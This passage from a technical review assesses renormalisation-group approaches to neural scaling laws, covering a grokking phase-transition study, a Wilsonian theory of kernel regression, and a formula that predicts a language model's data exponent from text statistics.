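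They then applied the algorithm repeatedly to 128 × 128 Ising systems, halving the width each time. Systems below the critical temperature became more ordered with each step, and systems above it became less ordered. This let them locate the critical temperature to within 1% and estimate the exponent ν as 1.0 ± 0.15 (the exact value is 1). The exponent describes how the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another, grows near the transition.

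This is real renormalisation with real exponents, but they describe the magnet, which the network is a tool for studying. The results don't describe the network's own loss. Even for magnets, the criterion is open to dispute. *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* (2021) argues that one should instead preserve the information that a block shares with its immediate boundary, to keep the coarse-grained couplings simple.

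Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, treated layer depth as the analogue of scale. They calculated the relative entropy between the original Ising model and its coarse-grained versions, and between the input of a random, untrained network and its later layers. Both rose steadily to a plateau. For the Ising chain with J = 1, their formulas give a relative entropy per original spin of 0.24 after one round of coarse-graining and 0.31 after two, with a plateau at 0.33.

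For the Ising model, the relative entropy can only increase, because each round replaces some spins, which were partly predictable from their neighbours, with complete uncertainty. The plateau is the amount of order in the original chain. The relative entropy also showed no change as the parameters passed through the critical points of the two-dimensional Ising model and the random networks, although critical points are the feature that matters most for exponents. Erdmenger and colleagues therefore regard the link between depth and renormalisation as a structural analogy that any layered probabilistic model shares. They add that it can't explain learning, because training changes the couplings, while renormalisation determines them from the original system.

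Berman and Klinger treat renormalisation as Bayesian inference in reverse. Each new observation narrows the range of plausible models, so removing observations makes the models harder to tell apart, much as coarse-graining blurs an image. The amount of data plays the role of scale. For example, with 100 measurements of a quantity, one can distinguish averages about 0.1 standard deviations apart, but with 25 measurements, one can only distinguish averages about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

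In the example, the squared error falls as 1/D whatever one measures, which is the uninformative variance-limited law. Using D as the scale looks promising for a theory of α_D, but an exponent that depends on the data would need an account of how a problem with few examples resembles a magnified version of one with many. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, note that the work linking renormalisation to Bayesian inference has no rescaling step, and they include one in their own theory of trained networks' outputs.

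Cotler and Rezchikov connect renormalisation with diffusion. In heat diffusion, fine ripples fade first, and after a time t only features wider than about √t remain. Diffusion time can therefore serve as the length scale, and a generative model that learns to reverse the diffusion restores the detail that renormalisation removes. Looking for a fixed point would also require shrinking all lengths by a factor of √t. Even then, the exponents found there would describe the images or physical fields being blurred, not how the model's loss depends on its size or the amount of training data.

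### A renormalisation account of grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples perfectly while doing poorly on new ones, and much later its test accuracy rises abruptly. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this rise as a phase transition and calculate critical exponents for it.

Their task is addition modulo 97, in which 60 + 50 gives 13. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons learned from half of all possible pairs, with a weight decay of 15. Across 30 runs with different starting weights and training pairs, the average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. All runs reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182. Chen and colleagues translate the quantities of a magnet as follows:

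| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Inverse of the training epoch |
| Distance from the transition | t = (epoch − 145)/145 |
| External field | (15 − weight decay)/2 |
| Magnetisation | Sum of all squared weights |
| Susceptibility (response to the field) | Variance of that sum across runs |
| Heat capacity | Variance of the training loss across runs |
| System size | The modulus, here 97 |

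Treating weight decay as an external field is clearly motivated, because weight decay multiplies the sum of squared weights just as an external field multiplies the magnetisation. Other correspondences are looser. Separate training runs are not samples from a system in thermal equilibrium, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Also, unlike the magnetisation of an Ising magnet, the sum of squared weights does not vanish on either side of the transition.

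Hidden neurons have no positions, so the next step is to construct a space for them. Chen and colleagues assign each neuron a "spin", the sum of its squared weights, and define the coupling J_ij of two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to their spins. The coupling is strong if the neurons respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights. They then give each neuron a coordinate x_i by minimising

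Σ |J_ij| (x_i − x_j)²,

with the average coordinate fixed at 0 and the sum of squares at 1. This places strongly coupled neurons close together. The order of the coordinates defines a chain of 500 equally spaced neurons.

Chen and colleagues coarse-grain the network by merging adjacent neurons in pairs, averaging the two spins and adding up the four couplings between each two pairs. They summarise the couplings using only the average strength between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours on the chain. They measure both averages before and after merging, at 13 epochs and 5 strengths of weight decay, which gives 65 examples of how a step changes them. In a linear fit to these examples, deviations along two particular directions are multiplied by 1.57 and −1.62 per step. They attribute the negative factor, which reverses the sign of the deviation at each step, to the use of only two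 averages.

Both deviations grow, so both directions are relevant. Chen and colleagues associate the first with weight decay and the second with training time, in agreement with the idea that reaching a critical point requires tuning both. Since each step halves the chain, b = 2, and the growth exponents are y_h = log₂ 1.57 = 0.652 for the field and y_t = log₂ 1.62 = 0.692 for temperature. Standard formulas for a one-dimensional system turn these two numbers into five critical exponents, which the team compared with direct measurements:

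| Exponent | Formula | From merging neurons | Measured directly | If y_t = y_h = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity | 2 − 1/y_t | 0.556 | 0.549 | 0.5 |
| Magnetisation | (1 − y_h)/y_t | 0.503 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| Susceptibility | (2y_h − 1)/y_t | 0.438 | 0.480 | 0.5 |
| Correlation length, ν | 1/y_t | 1.444 | 1.400 | 1.5 |
| Response to the field at t = 0 | y_h/(1 − y_h) | 1.870 | 2.001 | 2 |

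The two sets of values differ by 1% to 10%. Simply setting both growth exponents to 2/3, as in the last column, matches the measurements about as well. The comparison therefore supports values near these, but it is too coarse to confirm the details of the fitted map.

The measurement of ν is the most independent check. Chen and colleagues repeated the task with seven different moduli p and recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy. A transition in a finite magnet becomes sharper as the system grows, and by analogy the relative spread of these times should fall as p^(−1/ν). Doubling the modulus should reduce the spread by 38%, and the measured law gives 39%. The predicted and measured values of ν differ by 3%.

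This check does not use the constructed chain, which makes the agreement more impressive but harder to interpret. The chain consists of neurons, whose number stayed at 500, while the size in this test is the modulus p. It is a hypothesis that both follow the same exponent. Ordinary averaging also narrows the spread as problems grow, and would give an exponent of 0.5 if the number of independent influences grew as p, or 1 if it grew as p², as the number of training pairs does. The measured 0.71 lies between these, so it would be good to test competing explanations before crediting renormalisation.

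### How much depends on the choices

The most consequential choice is how to define the spin of a merged pair. Chen and colleagues use the average of the two spins. If they had used the sum, every new coupling would be four times smaller, the growth factors would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. In a standard calculation, only one normalisation lets the couplings settle at a fixed point, so the researcher is not free to choose. Here the fit is centred on the moment of grokking, not on a fixed point, so the map itself gives no reason to prefer the average.

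The fit also relies on few data. Configurations further from the central one get less weight. Those five epochs away get 0.21, and those with weight decay one unit higher or lower get 0.05. The combined weight of all 65 configurations is only about 1.6 times that of the central one, although the fit must determine three constants for each of the two averages. The reported condition number of 208 means that small errors in the measured couplings can change the result substantially.

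The evidence for a one-dimensional space is modest. The closest 2.5% of pairs on the chain have couplings 2.1 times as strong, on average, as the most distant 2.5%, whereas spins in a typical magnet interact only with near neighbours. Couplings show no decline with distance when the neurons are ordered randomly, but this is a weak comparison because the method orders the neurons to bring strong couplings together. Applying the same method to a matrix with shuffled entries would be more informative. The directly measured exponents for heat capacity and correlation length do support one dimension, since together they imply a dimension of 1.04.

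The direct measurements also involve choices. Each of the three fits against training time covers only about a factor of three in t, and each uses a different range of epochs. The variance of the squared weights, which stands in for the susceptibility, peaks at epoch 118, although a susceptibility should peak at the transition. Chen and colleagues fit its decline from epoch 153 to 171, with t counted from epoch 145. If t were counted from the peak instead, the same decline would give an exponent of about 1.4 rather than 0.48.

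### From a transition to a scaling law

Even a convincing theory of grokking would not determine the loss exponents. Its critical exponents describe how weights and fluctuations change near one moment in training, and these experiments never varied the number of neurons. The training set grew with the modulus, but so did the task, and the experiments measured when the transition happened.

Sudden transitions could still contribute to a smooth scaling law, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. But the exponent in that model comes from how often each skill is needed, so making every transition twice as sharp would leave it unchanged. We would therefore have to combine a theory of the individual transition with a theory of how skills are distributed in the data.

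None of these proposals has predicted the exponent with which loss falls as model size or data grows. The successful calculations concern magnets or the timing of a transition, and the more general analogies give no exponents. A renormalisation theory of scaling laws needs a coarse-graining step that acts on the quantities that determine the loss, along with a rescaling that relates networks trained on different amounts of data.

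## A renormalisation-group calculation for trained networks

Peraza Coppola and colleagues provide both a coarse-graining step and a rescaling. They coarse-grain the output of a trained network instead of its neurons or layers, and use the order of the kernel's principal directions as the scale. The leading directions correspond to long waves in a magnet, and later directions to short ones.

The calculation uses Wilsonian renormalisation, which removes the finest details of a field one thin shell at a time and tracks how the equations for the rest change. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) had already applied this method to networks close to the infinite-width limit, but its cutoff limited the range of inputs and was not directly connected to the amount of training data.

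### The output as a field

The theory assumes squared error, weight decay and gradient descent with added random noise, which runs until the weights reach a statistical equilibrium. The output of a very wide network is then a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Let f_k be the output's component along kernel direction k. Averaged over training sets, the components have a probability proportional to e^(−S), with

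S = ½ Σ_k [ f_k²/λ_k + (D/γ)(f_k − y_k)² ].

Here γ is the strength of the training noise, which acts as a ridge parameter. (Peraza Coppola and colleagues write κ for it, but κ already stands for the renormalised ridge.)

The first term holds each component near zero, most strongly where the kernel has little variance. The second pulls every component towards the target with equal strength. With α = 1 and λ_1 = 1, the factor 1/λ_k equals k², just as the energy of a wave in an ordinary field grows with the square of its momentum. Physicists call a term that is equally strong at all momenta a mass, so D/γ acts as a mass here.

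The average output along direction k is the target's component y_k multiplied by λ_k/(λ_k + γ/D). This share is one half when λ_k = γ/D, which gives a learnability threshold of

k* = (D/γ)^(1/(1+α)).

For α = 1, k* is 100 when D/γ is 10,000, and 1,000 when D/γ is 1,000,000. When k* is 100, the average network has learned 99% of the 10th direction, 50% of the 100th and 1% of the 1,000th.

The loss of the average output is roughly the target's weight beyond the threshold:

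Σ k^−(1+β) over k > k* ∝ k*^(−β) = (D/γ)^(−β/(1+α)).

At a fixed ridge, α_D = β/(1+α). Gradient descent on fixed features gave the same exponent for training time, with the learning rate times the number of steps replacing D/γ.

A single network's output also fluctuates around the average because of training noise. Each learned direction adds a variance of about γ/D, and each unlearned one adds about λ_k. Their sum falls as (D/γ)^(−α/(1+α)). If α is smaller than β, this part of the loss falls more slowly than the rest and eventually dominates, unless the outputs of many runs are averaged.

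### How the ridge changes the exponent

For the same spectrum, regression with a vanishing ridge and noiseless targets gave α_D = β, which is twice as large when α = 1. The difference comes from the unresolved directions, which raise the effective ridge. With unlimited features, the earlier equation for the renormalised ridge is equivalent to

Dκ = γ + Σ_k λ_kκ/(λ_k + κ).

A direction adds its whole variance λ_k to the ridge if it lies far beyond the threshold, and κ if it lies far before the threshold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues keep only γ, which is accurate when γ is much larger than the sum of these contributions.

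The sum is proportional to k*^(−α), so it shrinks as the learner resolves more directions. If γ is negligible, the effective ridge shrinks with it, and k* grows in proportion to D. If γ is fixed and large, the effective ridge stays where it is, and k* grows only as D^(1/(1+α)). Here are the thresholds for α = 1 and γ = 0.01:

| Examples D | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
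| k* from γ alone | 32 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| k* with the full effective ridge | 6 | 49 | 247 | 925 | 3,085 |
| k* with no ridge | 6 | 64 | 637 | 6,366 | 63,662 |

In the first row, 10 examples correspond to 32 directions, which is impossible. The middle row starts close to the ridgeless values and ends close to those for γ alone. With β = 1, the loss exponent would fall from about 0.9 at the left of the table to about 0.5 at the right, even though the data and the ridge stay the same.

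Label noise also changes the exponents. For α = 1 and β = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes 16 times as much data at a fixed ridge, with or without label noise. Lowering the ridge to zero reduces this to 4 times if the labels are noiseless, and tuning the ridge reduces it to 8 times if they are noisy. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, map out these regimes. They show that with noisy labels the excess loss can decay with the noiseless exponent at first and switch to the noisy one as the sample grows, and they observe this crossover on real datasets too. Predicting α_D therefore requires knowing the label noise and how the ridge changes with D, as well as α and β.

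### Removing directions without rescaling

An earlier Wilsonian calculation derives the growth of the ridge one direction at a time. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, start at the far end of the list. At each training input, they treat the contribution of the last direction as a random number with variance λ_k, independent of the other directions. Averaging over it leaves a regression on the remaining directions with the ridge raised from γ to γ + λ_k. After the removal of every direction beyond k, the ridge is

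γ + λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …

They stop at the first learnable direction, where λ_k equals the current ridge divided by D. If γ = 0, the ridge at that point is about k^(−α)/α, so the condition becomes

k^−(1+α) = k^(−α)/(αD), or k = αD.

The number of learned directions is proportional to the number of examples, and for β = α the loss falls as D^(−α). With a large fixed γ, the same condition gives D^(−α/(1+α)). The scheme reproduces both exponents but predicts the level of the loss less accurately. For α = 1, it puts the threshold at D, while the full equation gives 0.64D because the partly learned directions near the threshold also add to the ridge. Howard and colleagues expect only the right order of magnitude, because their approximation needs a ridge much larger than the loss and the two are comparable at the threshold.

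The method can also treat directions that are not independent. In one example, the input x is a single Gaussian number, the kernel contains only the directions x and x² − 1, and the target is x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both. Because x determines x² − 1, removing the second direction adds more noise at some inputs than at others, which makes the ridge depend on x. The calculation then predicts that the average output has a small negative slope along x, whereas standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Regressions on many samples of 100 points confirmed the effect, but with the main settings the slope is at most 0.03 in size, for a target whose typical values are around 11.

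Howard and colleagues remove directions but do not rescale what remains, so one cannot compare the action before and after a step. They leave to future work the questions of which terms are relevant and whether networks fall into universality classes.

### One renormalisation step

Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the rescaling, along with a term that makes the network slightly non-Gaussian:

U · D · [ Σ_k (f_k − y_k)² ]².

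One source of this term is a small fourth-power penalty on the errors. Expanding the fourth power gives products of four directions, summed over the training examples. If the values of the directions at these examples behave like independent random numbers, only products in which the directions pair up contribute to the sum. The principal directions of CIFAR-10 images approximately meet this condition. Finite width also produces a term of nearly the same form in a linear network with one hidden layer, but with the opposite sign and a strength proportional to 1/width.

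The step is simplest when β = 1 + α, so take α = 1 and β = 2, with a list of 1,000 directions. To halve the list, set ℓ = 2:

1. Remove directions 501 to 1,000. If U = 0, they are independent of the rest, so removing them changes nothing else. If U is positive, their errors slightly strengthen the pull on the remaining directions towards the target.
2. Renumber the remaining directions as k′ = ℓk, so that the list ends at 1,000 again.
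3. Rescale the outputs by f_k = ℓ^((1+β)/2) f′_k′, so that the target follows the same power law in the new numbering.

The new action has the same form as the old one, but different constants. The ratio D/γ is ℓ^(1+α) = 4 times as large. If the ratio was 10,000, it is now 40,000. The threshold is still at the same direction, but that direction's number has changed from 100 to 200.

In the quartic term, the sum in the bracket gains a factor of ℓ^(1+β) from the squared outputs and 1/ℓ from the wider spacing of the directions, so it grows as ℓ^β. The bracket is squared, so U grows as ℓ^(2β), or 16-fold in this example. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call 2β the native scaling exponent. The mass and the quartic term are both relevant because they grow.

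### Scaling intervals

The native exponent is correct for only part of the quartic term's effect. After the step, the surviving directions are numbered 2, 4, 6 and so on. The average error varies smoothly along this list, so one can interpolate it across the gaps and treat the list as complete. The fluctuations are independent from one direction to the next, so they cannot be interpolated, and there are only half as many as in a complete list. A contribution in which two factors of the quartic term pair up through a fluctuation therefore lacks one factor of ℓ and grows as ℓ^(2β−1).

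A magnet of finite size also has a discrete set of waves, but its spins interact locally, so the discreteness makes no difference on scales much smaller than the magnet. The momenta of any four interacting waves in the magnet must also add up to zero. The network's quartic term couples every direction to every other, however far apart they are on the list, so it is non-local, and it conserves nothing like momentum. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the single scaling exponent with a scaling interval, here from 2β − 1 to 2β. In the example, halving the list multiplies the effects of the quartic term by between 8 and 16. The term is certainly relevant if the whole interval is above zero and certainly irrelevant if the whole interval is below zero.

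Discreteness also removes the fixed point that makes renormalisation so useful for magnets. Including the directions removed at each step, the strength of the quartic term obeys

ℓ dU/dℓ = 2βU − 2ΛDU²(c²/ℓ + cd²),

where Λ is the length of the list, and d and c are the mean and variance of the error in the direction being removed. The corresponding equation for an Ising magnet has the form εU − CU² with constant C, so growth stops when U reaches ε/C. This is the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which gives the magnet exponents that differ from those of the Gaussian theory.

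In the network's equation, the coefficient of U² changes with ℓ, partly through an explicit factor of 1/ℓ, so no constant nonzero value of U keeps the terms balanced. With the cd² term, they could balance at a value of U that changes with ℓ, but that value is typically too large for the approximation to hold. Wherever the approximation is valid, the rescaling term dominates, leaving only the Gaussian fixed point at U = 0 and D/γ = 0. Its exponents follow directly from the assumed α and β.

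### Why more data makes the network Gaussian

The procedure stops when the end of the list reaches the threshold k*, because the remaining directions are learnable and no longer scale freely. More data raises k*, so the flow stops earlier and the quartic term can grow less. With 10,000 directions, α = 1 and β = 2, a D/γ of 10,000 shrinks the list by a factor of 100, and U grows by a factor of up to 10^8. When D/γ is a million, the list shrinks only by a factor of 10, and U grows by a factor of up to 10^4. At a fixed ridge, D is 100 times larger in the second case, so the combined strength D·U at the end of the flow is 100 times smaller. In general, this final value of D·U falls as 1/D when β = 1 + α.

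The theory's central claim is that two networks with the same kernel spectrum and target approach the same Gaussian-process law as the data grow, though different quartic terms may make them perform differently on small datasets. A similar effect in physics is asymptotic freedom, in which the force between quarks weakens at short distances.

For a quartic penalty, a simpler argument leads to the same place. Let E be the remaining squared error. To a first approximation, the quartic term raises D/γ by a fraction 4UγE, so its influence fades as the error does. Fourth powers of small errors are negligible next to their squares. The corrections to the average output's loss should therefore be proportional to the loss multiplied by E, which has one part that falls as (D/γ)^(−β/(1+α)) and another that falls as (D/γ)^(−α/(1+α)). The products fall as

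(D/γ)^(−2β/(1+α)) and (D/γ)^(−(α+β)/(1+α)),

and these are the exponents that Peraza Coppola and colleagues obtain from the flow equations. The renormalisation group is thus not essential for the exponents of the corrections. It does improve the predictions for individual directions.

The universality is also narrower than in magnets. It applies to the strength of the non-Gaussian terms, but the loss exponent still depends on the data through α and β, so two image collections with different spectra would approach different scaling laws.

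### Numerical tests

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the predictions for individual directions on linear networks with a quartic penalty. They used artificial data with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, set U to 0.05, and ran the noisy training for 50 million steps. The flow equations predicted the mean and variance of the error in each direction well, and clearly better than the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction in U. Their predictions of the mean were least accurate in the middle of the list, near the threshold between learned and unlearned directions.

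The evidence for the corrected learning curves is weaker, because it comes from comparing two versions of the theory rather than from measuring the curves in trained networks. One version solves the flow equations numerically and adds up the loss over all directions, and the other uses a sum of power laws. They agree above roughly 1,000 examples for the Gaussian process and above roughly a million for the non-Gaussian one. In both versions, the slope of the non-Gaussian curve approaches that of the Gaussian curve.

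Convergence is slow at these exponents. The average output's loss falls as (D/γ)^(−0.25), and the fluctuations fall as (D/γ)^(−0.17). Relative to the total loss, the largest correction also falls as (D/γ)^(−0.17), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as much data. A positive U lowers the loss, but this effect shrinks as D grows, so a straight line fitted over a limited range would be too shallow. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the deviations may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

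### Settings that transfer between sizes

Developers often tune settings such as the learning rate and weight decay on small models and carry them over to large ones, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. Peraza Coppola and colleagues propose that this works when the small and large models lie on the same renormalisation trajectory. In that case, coarse-graining the large model produces the small one, and the two behave alike in the directions they share.

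They demonstrated this by varying the amount of data instead of the model size. The first system had 1,000 examples and γ of about 3.98, which puts the threshold at 100. With only 500 examples and the same settings, the threshold fell to about 56 (ignoring the quartic term) and the errors grew. The flow equations for ℓ = 2 show how to compensate. Most of the adjustment keeps D/γ and D·U constant by halving γ to about 2.0 and doubling U to 0.1. Accounting for the removed directions lowers γ further, to roughly 1.7 by a first-order estimate. With the adjusted settings, the smaller system's average errors matched those of the larger one in the directions they share.

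This works here because the ridge is strong and 500 examples are still far more than the number of directions to be learned. It would eventually fail with repeated halving, because the formula for k* would give more directions than the sample has examples, as in the first column of the table above. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration depends on strong regularisation.

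Changing the width is the more useful case. They conjecture that one should adjust the other settings along with the width to keep the relevant constants, measured at the small system's threshold, the same. Transfer would then be a calculation, but nobody can do it until someone works out how width enters the flow equations. The theory would also have to handle overfitting. At present it neglects differences between training sets, so its training and test errors are identical.

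### Where the theory applies

The calculation assumes a power-law kernel and target, squared error with a weak quartic term, and a large ridge. Removing directions also generates a six-fold interaction, which the calculation drops because it is proportional to U². Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, could lead to the same quartic term with a different coefficient. This would be a useful form of universality, but they have not tested the suggestion.

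For β below 0, the Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable, and the quartic term would no longer fade with more data. The target's squared weights then fall more slowly than 1/k, so their sum grows without limit as more terms are included. Peraza Coppola and colleagues consider this instability consistent with the result of Bordelon and colleagues that feature learning changes the time exponent for difficult targets. However, the boundaries differ, since in the present notation feature learning improves Bordelon's exponent for any β below 1 + α, including values for which the Gaussian fixed point is stable. Bordelon's theory also follows training time in networks with strong feature learning, while Peraza Coppola's follows the amount of data in networks that stay close to a fixed kernel.

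One existing measurement is evidence against the prediction that networks become more like their kernels as the data grow. On the two-class version of CIFAR-5M, the convolutional network had a larger data exponent than its infinitely wide kernel, so its advantage widened with more data. The curves could still converge at larger sample sizes, but it seems more likely that the network's features change too much for a theory of weak corrections to apply. If so, the Gaussian law is the wrong starting point for calculating the network's exponent.

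## Predicting a language model's exponent from the statistics of text

A theory built on a fixed kernel will work poorly for data that kernels can't learn efficiently, and text may be such data. Another approach is to work out how much of the text's structure can be learned from a given amount of data. This approach grew out of experiments on artificial languages with known rules, and has led to a formula for the data exponent α_D that requires two measurements on a corpus and no kernel.

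### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of datasets generated by simple grammars. A grammar generates an example by replacing a class label with a pair of symbols, then replacing each of those with a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the bottom level, which is the network's input. Every symbol has m possible replacements, which act as synonyms. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and two different symbols never share a replacement, so the input determines the label.

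With 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 synonyms per symbol and three levels, the grammar generates 8^8, or about 17 million, different inputs. In the experiments, networks with two layers needed a training set proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the input's length. Networks deeper than the hierarchy needed only about

D ≈ (number of classes) · m^(number of levels),

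which is 4,096 here. Deep networks that stayed in the kernel regime again needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree.

Deep networks do better because synonyms have the same correlation with the label. Given enough examples, a network can detect these correlations and represent all synonyms of a symbol the same way. This halves the effective length of the input, and the next layer can repeat the process. A kernel with fixed features can't regroup its inputs like this. Swapping synonyms stopped affecting the trained networks at about the training-set size at which they learned the task.

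### How more data reveal longer contexts

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) turned the model into a language task in which a network predicts the last symbol from all the others. Two symbols from the same pair are strongly correlated, and each further level up to their common ancestor weakens the correlation by a factor of m. Each level also doubles the distance between the symbols in the text, so the correlation falls roughly as n^(−c) with distance n, where c = ln m/ln 2.

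Correlations measured from D examples have a sampling error of order 1/√D, so weaker correlations can't be distinguished from noise. For a grammar with 32 symbols and 8 synonyms, the correlation with the previous symbol becomes detectable at about 340 examples. Detecting correlations up to 3 symbols back takes 22,000 examples, and up to 7 back takes 1.4 million. The loss of transformers trained on this grammar fell in steps near these sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the input, the loss levelled off after the corresponding step, so the benefit of more data came from using more of the context.

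The steps follow a power law because each further level of the tree in this grammar divides the excess loss by about 4 and requires 64 times as much data, which gives α_D ≈ ln 4/ln 64 = 1/3. Sudden steps also add up to a scaling law in the puzzle task of Michaud and colleagues, but in this grammar the steps come from the depth of the hierarchy rather than the rarity of skills.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested whether rarity also matters. They gave the rules at one level frequencies proportional to k^−(1+a). When the network had to recover the class label, its error fell with exponent a/(1+a), as in the skills model. When it had to predict the next token, the frequencies changed the details of the learning curve but did not change its exponent.

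Cagnetta and Wyart also trained small transformers to predict Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia one character at a time. In the plays, correlations fell with an exponent c of about 1.4, so the usable context should grow as D^(1/2.8). The loss of networks with different context lengths levelled off at the training-set sizes this implies. However, they still obtained α_D by fitting the loss.

### From two measurements to an exponent

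In their 2026 work on natural language, Cagnetta and colleagues dispensed with the grammar and derived α_D itself. The derivation has four steps.

1. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, measure how much more often ν appears n tokens after μ than it would by chance:
C_μν(n) = P(μ, then ν after n tokens) − P(μ)P(ν).
The largest singular value of this table, which measures its strongest pattern, falls as n^(−c). This defines the correlation exponent c.
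2. With D tokens of text, sampling noise of order D^(−1/2) hides any weaker pattern. Setting n^(−c) equal to D^(−1/2) gives a horizon, the greatest distance at which the model can learn to use a token: n* ∝ D^(1/(2c)).
3. Let H_n be the uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the previous n tokens. It approaches a floor H_∞ as a power law, H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−g), which defines the entropy exponent g.
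4. A model that makes the best use of n* tokens has a loss of H_(n*). Its reducible loss is therefore proportional to (n*)^(−g), or D^(−g/(2c)).

The result is

α_D = g/(2c).

With c = 0.88, ten times the data lengthens the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7. If g is 0.325, this lowers the reducible loss by 35%. The grammar with 32 symbols has c = 3 and g = 2, which again gives an exponent of 1/3.

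The fourth step contains a strong assumption. Being able to detect that a distant token matters is different from knowing how to use it, and the model may need much more data for that. If the loss from imperfect use of tokens within the horizon falls as D^(−δ), the full result is

α_D = min(δ, g/(2c)).

The simple formula holds only if δ is the larger of the two, which means the model learns to use new context faster than the horizon grows. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this condition to fail for shallow networks, kernels and models that count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

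The exponents in the spectral theories depend on the network's kernel. Here the exponent depends on g and c, which are properties of the corpus, so all architectures that learn quickly enough within the horizon should share it. The theory ignores model size and compute by assuming that the model is large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the data limit its loss. It therefore gives no α_N, does not predict a plateau for small models, and cannot be used to decide how to divide a compute budget. It also predicts only the slope of the learning curve, not the height.

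### The tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on both, with 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. On TinyStories they also trained reduced versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For each amount of data, they trained a separate model from scratch, usually for 8 to 20 passes. They tuned the training settings and checked whether larger models did better, so that only the amount of data would limit performance.

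The paper estimates H_n by taking the model trained on the most data and measuring its loss on tokens with exactly n tokens before them. This loss is an upper bound on H_n and should approach it as the training data grow. The paper obtains c by counting pairs of tokens in the text.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
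| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α_D, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α_D, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted α_D, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

The fitted values are 95% intervals for the slope of the best loss at each amount of data, starting from the smallest. All of them overlap with the predictions. For a given number of points, the intervals for the two corpora don't overlap, which conflicts with the view in *Neural Scaling Universality* that exponents hardly depend on the data.

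The prediction is much more precise for TinyStories than for WikiText. For TinyStories, halving the reducible loss should take about 42 times as much data, with a range of 33 to 56 from the error bars. For WikiText, it should take about 136 times as much, with a range of 65 to 390, which is wide enough that many theories would pass the test. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from c.

A second test uses the loss at each context length n separately. Predicting a token from the previous 40 tokens should require 4^(2c) times as much data as predicting it from the previous 10, or about 11.5 times for TinyStories. The loss should be lower by a factor of 4^g, or about 1.6. Dividing the data by n^(2c) and multiplying the loss by n^g should therefore make the curves for all n coincide. They did coincide closely for the GPT-2-style models on both corpora, and the match became visibly worse when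 Cagnetta and colleagues moved c outside its error bars. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the overall slope, because the curves for all context lengths have to line up using two numbers measured in advance.

The LLaMA-style models are an exception, because their curves coincide best when c is between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A c of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, but the overall loss of these models is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain why the two tests favour different values of c.

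### How independent is the prediction?

The formula has no adjustable constants, but g is estimated from the losses of trained language models. g describes how the loss varies with position in the text at one amount of data, while α_D describes how it varies with the amount of data, so the prediction isn't circular in the obvious sense. But an imperfect model can distort the estimate. If it has learned short contexts well and long ones badly, its loss falls too slowly with n, and the estimate of g is too small. On TinyStories, the estimate was consistent across several kinds of model, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the training text, so a large distortion is unlikely at short range. On WikiText, the loss had settled at only the first few context lengths, so the central estimate of g is based on three points.

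Another difficulty is that the theory describes the loss above the floor H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the whole loss, both for g and for the measured α_D, which makes both slopes too shallow. If the reducible share of the loss is about the same in both fits, the errors cancel, and the measured slopes can still satisfy α_D = g/(2c). The agreement is therefore meaningful, but the values 0.185 and 0.141 are more comparable to Kaplan's 0.095, which also describes the whole loss, than to Hoffmann's 0.28. Different floors could also explain part of the difference between the two corpora. A floor would help explain why the fitted slope for TinyStories becomes shallower as larger datasets enter the fit, though Cagnetta and colleagues also expect the formula to fail once the horizon nears the model's maximum context.

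Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. The value 0.94 comes from six distances in the first range. Cagnetta and colleagues chose this range because the horizon stays within it in their experiments. If they are right, the learning curve should bend when more data push the horizon past 32 tokens, and the second power law would predict the new slope. That would be a grade 4 prediction, and a risky one, because a smooth power law fitted to the existing data would miss the bend.

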